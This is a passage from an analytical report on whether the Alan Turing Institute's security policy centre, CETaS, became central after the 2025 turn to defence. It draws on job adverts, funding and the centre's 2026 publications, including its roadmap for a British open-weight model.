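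That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which problem the government was trying to solve. Clement-Jones said that a defence focus was not "inherently problematic", but objected to using it as "cover for broader institutional failure". The midterm review gives his objection some support, since only one of its five recommendations is about what the Turing should study. The other four deal with governance, scientific scrutiny, stakeholders and value for money, which the institute would have needed to address whatever subject Kyle had chosen.

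## Did the turn to defence make CETaS central?

After Kyle's letter, the Turing made security its top priority. CETaS had worked on security since 2022, so its subject became more important to the institute. But in 2026, most of the publicly visible new posts, money and responsibilities went to other teams.

### A reworded mission

In January 2026, CETaS still described its mission as it had at its launch, as informing UK security policy through research. By the summer the wording had changed. In an advert for a research associate, the Alan Turing Institute gave the mission as "to strengthen UK security through pioneering research and insights on emerging technologies". It listed three kinds of work:

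- advising the national security community on using AI effectively and responsibly
- assessing threats and opportunities, such as AI-enabled disinformation and competition between states
- shaping policy, for example by studying public attitudes or advising on changes to the law

The new mission is closer to what ministers wanted, because it makes security the goal of CETaS's research. But CETaS was already doing all three kinds of work before 2025, so its mandate has changed more in wording than in scope. Neither the mission nor the list mentions defence, which by then had its own policy team.

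### A second policy centre

CETaS sits in the Turing's Defence and National Security directorate alongside the AI for Cyber Defence centre, whose work led to the new mission to protect critical infrastructure. In an August 2026 advert for that programme, the institute said that energy and water companies rely on old control systems that they can't patch without disrupting operations or invalidating a safety certificate. In this engineering project, researchers will build virtual copies of these systems and develop AI agents that make the systems harder to attack.

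The other neighbour, AI for Data-Driven Advantage (AIDA), is more of a rival. The Turing set up AIDA in April 2026 as a research centre on AI for the armed forces. In July it advertised for a deputy lead to help run AIDA's policy research, write public reports and build relationships with senior defence officials (Alan Turing Institute, 2026). Apart from its military focus, the job closely resembles a post at CETaS.

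Before AIDA became a centre, it also shared researchers with CETaS. The author notes in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describe Anna Knack as lead researcher at CETaS and leader of AIDA's defence policy research. Natasha Karner worked in both. The notes date from January, three months before AIDA launched as a centre, so the centre evidently grew out of research that a senior CETaS researcher was already leading.

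It is less clear that AIDA took this work away from CETaS. The notes place AIDA's policy research at "the Turing", so that research may never have formally belonged to CETaS. A September 2025 report by Knack and others on checking AI in uncrewed military systems came out as a Turing report, whereas a comparable 2024 study for national security appeared in CETaS's series. The July advert does not name AIDA's policy lead or show whether Knack or Karner has left CETaS.

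The two centres have most likely divided the work, with AIDA dealing with the Ministry of Defence, the front-line commands and Nato, and CETaS keeping intelligence, policing and disinformation. If so, CETaS stopped being the directorate's only policy centre just as the institute was expanding its defence work.

Even the centre's current leader is hard to identify. Government Transformation's *AI pivotal for national security decisions* named Alexander Babuta as director in 2024. Neither the Turing's 2026 adverts for the directorate nor the author notes in the January paper name a director of CETaS. Babuta may still hold the post, but two senior research associates, Sam Stockwell and Ardi Janjeva, spoke to the press about the centre's main reports in early 2026.

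### What the job adverts show about money

CETaS has no published budget, so the Turing's recruitment is the best available evidence of where money is going, though it is weak evidence. The table shows four posts that the institute advertised between July and October 2026.

| Post | Team | Contract | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research associate | CETaS | One year, possible extension | £45,000–£50,000 |
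| Deputy lead | AIDA | Permanent | £66,482–£77,761 |
| Researcher on infrastructure security | Defence directorate | 12 months | £45,505–£51,241 |
| Distinguished scientist, sovereign language modelling | Fundamental Research | Permanent | £96,000–£115,000 |

The CETaS job pays the least, but it is also junior, so the salaries are weak evidence of how the institute values the centre. The contracts are slightly better evidence. The directorate also advertised a permanent post that summer at £45,505 to £51,241, so it did not limit permanent contracts to senior staff. But the infrastructure researcher on the Turing's flagship defence mission also got a 12-month contract, so a short contract does not necessarily mean that the institute neglects the work.

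A one-year contract may just match a one-year grant, and a vacancy may replace someone who left rather than add to the team. But the adverts show that the Turing was still hiring for CETaS a year after Kyle's letter, and that it had found money for permanent staff at a newer policy centre.

AIDA's funding may not be secure either. The Turing wanted a deputy lead with a record of winning government grants, who could improve the centre's "financial sustainability". The CETaS associate would also help to find funding, so both centres apparently have to bring in some of their own income.

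Building software can attract larger grants than giving policy advice. AiTASHA, for example, is a two-year project to help intelligence analysts decide which data to review first and what to collect next. It has a budget of £1.25 million, according to the UK government's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*. The University of Warwick put the grant at £1 million, perhaps because research councils usually pay 80% of a project's full cost. The Turing shares the work with Warwick and several other universities.

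AiTASHA covers a similar subject to the study CETaS wrote for GCHQ in 2024, but it is funded to develop new AI tools. The project may have begun before Kyle's letter, so it is evidence of how funders spend money on intelligence research but doesn't show what changed in 2025.

### What CETaS has published since the letter

CETaS's publications are stronger evidence that it became central. Since July 2025 it has produced substantial reports on several subjects that matter to the government, but only some have much to do with the armed forces.

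The paper by Karner and colleagues, which CETaS published in January 2026, is the closest to Kyle's request. It covers AI assurance, which means checking that an AI system does what it should, complies with the law and suits its intended setting. The researchers reviewed government guidance and held 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. Since the interviews began only weeks after the letter, CETaS had probably planned the project beforehand.

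The researchers found large differences between security bodies. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early and mostly check it themselves. GCHQ has publicly released one of its tools, which stores AI models with records of how they work. Interviewees said defence had "pockets of excellence" but lacked skilled staff and secure computing. The police had paid the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory had subcontracted a private company.

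Outside firms could do more of this checking, but government buyers often don't know what to ask for, and secrecy makes it hard for them to explain their needs to suppliers. Karner and colleagues suggested training for buyers, a central advice point and certification for firms. The technology department was already planning a certification scheme and an £11 million innovation fund, so the paper supported both policies but didn't originate them.

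A month later, CETaS published a report on AI-generated disinformation after terror attacks and other crises. According to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026), the team interviewed 25 experts and simulated an incident. The report identified at least 15 major crises worldwide since July 2024 in which AI had contributed to the problem, including the aftermath of the Southport murders. People used deepfakes and networks of automated accounts, and tried to corrupt the sources that companies use to train AI models.

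The researchers wanted the government to set thresholds for when such a campaign requires escalation, and to agree in advance how AI companies would share data. They also asked the companies to display warnings when users ask a chatbot about an unfolding event. This is more a policing and public safety problem than a military one, but it fits the wider idea of "resilience" that the midterm review put at the core of the institute's mission.

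In April CETaS examined 15 emerging approaches to building advanced AI. Its researchers expected progress to come from combining several techniques, such as further training after the initial build and better use of software tools, rather than from larger models alone. They recommended a standing team to assess AI developments for national security, according to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*. They also wanted secure facilities for testing advanced systems and faster adoption of AI in the public sector.

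The government would have reason to want advice on all this. There is little public sign that it has acted on these recommendations, though a few months is a short time to create a new government function.

### The plan for a British model

CETaS published its most ambitious work in autumn 2026: a paper on AI sovereignty in September and a roadmap to 2030 in November. In the roadmap, it proposed a medium-sized British open-weight model, meaning one that people could download and run on their own computers. The first build would come in late 2027, and the Turing would have a technical role.

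The Turing's new chief executive, George Williamson, wanted something similar. In October, he told the Guardian that the UK should not "depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control", as Stan reported. The US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models in June, and Williamson feared that political or commercial pressure could cut the UK off again. He said defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare now rely on AI. The Turing could not match the budgets of the big AI companies, he said, but it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

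On 23 October the Turing advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* to lead this work. The recruit would oversee everything from preparing the data and training medium-scale models to compressing them to run on limited hardware. Some of the models might operate in classified settings.

CETaS, Williamson and the recruiters therefore agreed on the main point, that Britain should build models of a realistic size and let others compete to build the largest ones. But CETaS wanted an open-weight model, while Williamson stressed national ownership and the recruiters stressed secure use in their advert. The Turing could reconcile these aims by releasing a general model and adapting a private version for sensitive work.

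CETaS's published roadmap did not prompt Williamson's interview or the advert, because both came before it. The September paper or an early draft of the roadmap could have prompted them. In April, before Williamson arrived, CETaS had also questioned the focus on ever-larger models. But it is equally possible that CETaS wrote the roadmap to fit a plan the leadership had already made.

Many others were promoting the same idea. Kyle had asked the Turing for sovereign capabilities in 2025. In June 2026 the British company Cosine signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to help it build a UK model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, according to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026). In October the government's advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, urged it to develop a sovereignty plan, as *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*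 (Daws, 2026) reported. The government also had a £1.1 billion plan, according to *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* (SC Media UK).

So many others advocated the same thing that agreement between CETaS and Williamson is weak evidence that either persuaded the other. A board paper or ministerial statement crediting CETaS would be much stronger evidence, but none appears to be public.

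The risk of being cut off is also a weak argument for the proposal, because the maker of a foreign open-weight model can't switch it off remotely once someone in Britain has downloaded it. The case for a British model depends on wanting to control the training data, inspect how the model was built and guarantee future versions. Those are reasonable aims, but the government would have to decide whether they are worth the cost.

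If the Turing does build a model, most of the new jobs will probably be outside CETaS. Other teams could receive nearly all the money even if CETaS wins the argument for a British model. The distinguished scientist will report to the head of Fundamental Research and be the institute's "senior scientific authority" on the subject. The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems* advertised another senior scientific post in the same directorate on the same day.

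CETaS, the institute's own national security policy centre, did not lead the earlier planning on defence either. The board gave that task to an outside adviser, Blythe Crawford, who had run the RAF's Air and Space Warfare Centre, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025). CETaS may have contributed to Crawford's work.

### Can CETaS still criticise its customers?

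CETaS learns a lot from being close to the security services. Its team meets government and industry partners every quarter to discuss new technology (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026, *CETaS Outlook*). For the assurance paper, an official described how one intelligence organisation reviews its AI models internally, which most academics would struggle to find out.

In exchange for this access, the government has some say over who does the research. Applicants for the CETaS job had to be eligible for security clearance, and by applying they agreed that the Turing could pass their names, addresses and dates of birth to its defence and security partners for a check before any job offer. For posts that need higher clearance, the partners' restrictions can exclude people because of their nationality, place of birth or foreign connections. This is ordinary security practice, and there is no evidence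 that the partners screen out critics, but it does narrow the range of people who can work there.

*The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D*, an opinion piece on the Liberal Democrat website Lib Dem Voice, argued that national security work needs specialist oversight and transparency, and that mixing it into a general public institute weakens both. It reported support for a separate defence AI institution instead. That might protect the Turing's civilian research but would do little for CETaS, which would presumably move to the new body and depend on the same customers.

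CETaS has so far continued to criticise the government in public. In the February report, its researchers said that existing crisis plans could not cope with AI disinformation. Karner and colleagues quoted interviewees who called defence's AI checks "nascent" and "not mature". According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, CETaS said in an earlier report with the university that the police lacked the tools to deal with AI-enabled crime.

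These are real criticisms, but security bodies can accept them. In each case, CETaS called for the state to do more, for instance by setting up an AI crime taskforce in the National Crime Agency. Officials can use such a report to ask the Treasury for money. A recommendation that an agency stop using an AI system would test the centre's independence more, but the main published recommendations of these three reports do not include one.

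CETaS has some protection. Its January paper is free to read and reuse, and Imperial College London's Centre for Sectoral Economic Performance supported the research, so security bodies are not its only source of support. AIDA may also help by taking on some of the work closest to the military. The Turing expects AIDA's deputy lead to mentor researchers "in line with Defence's feedback and requirements", while the CETaS advert contains nothing as deferential.

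Open publication is harder to judge. In 2025 CETaS urged standard risk reviews before researchers publish work on AI, to protect it from espionage and theft, according to Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security*. Such reviews can be sensible when a paper might help a hostile state, but they could also give a sponsor an excuse to hold back an embarrassing paper. The Turing does not appear to have published any rule allowing CETaS to release findings over a sponsor's objection, and if a sponsor blocked a report, outsiders would probably not hear about it.
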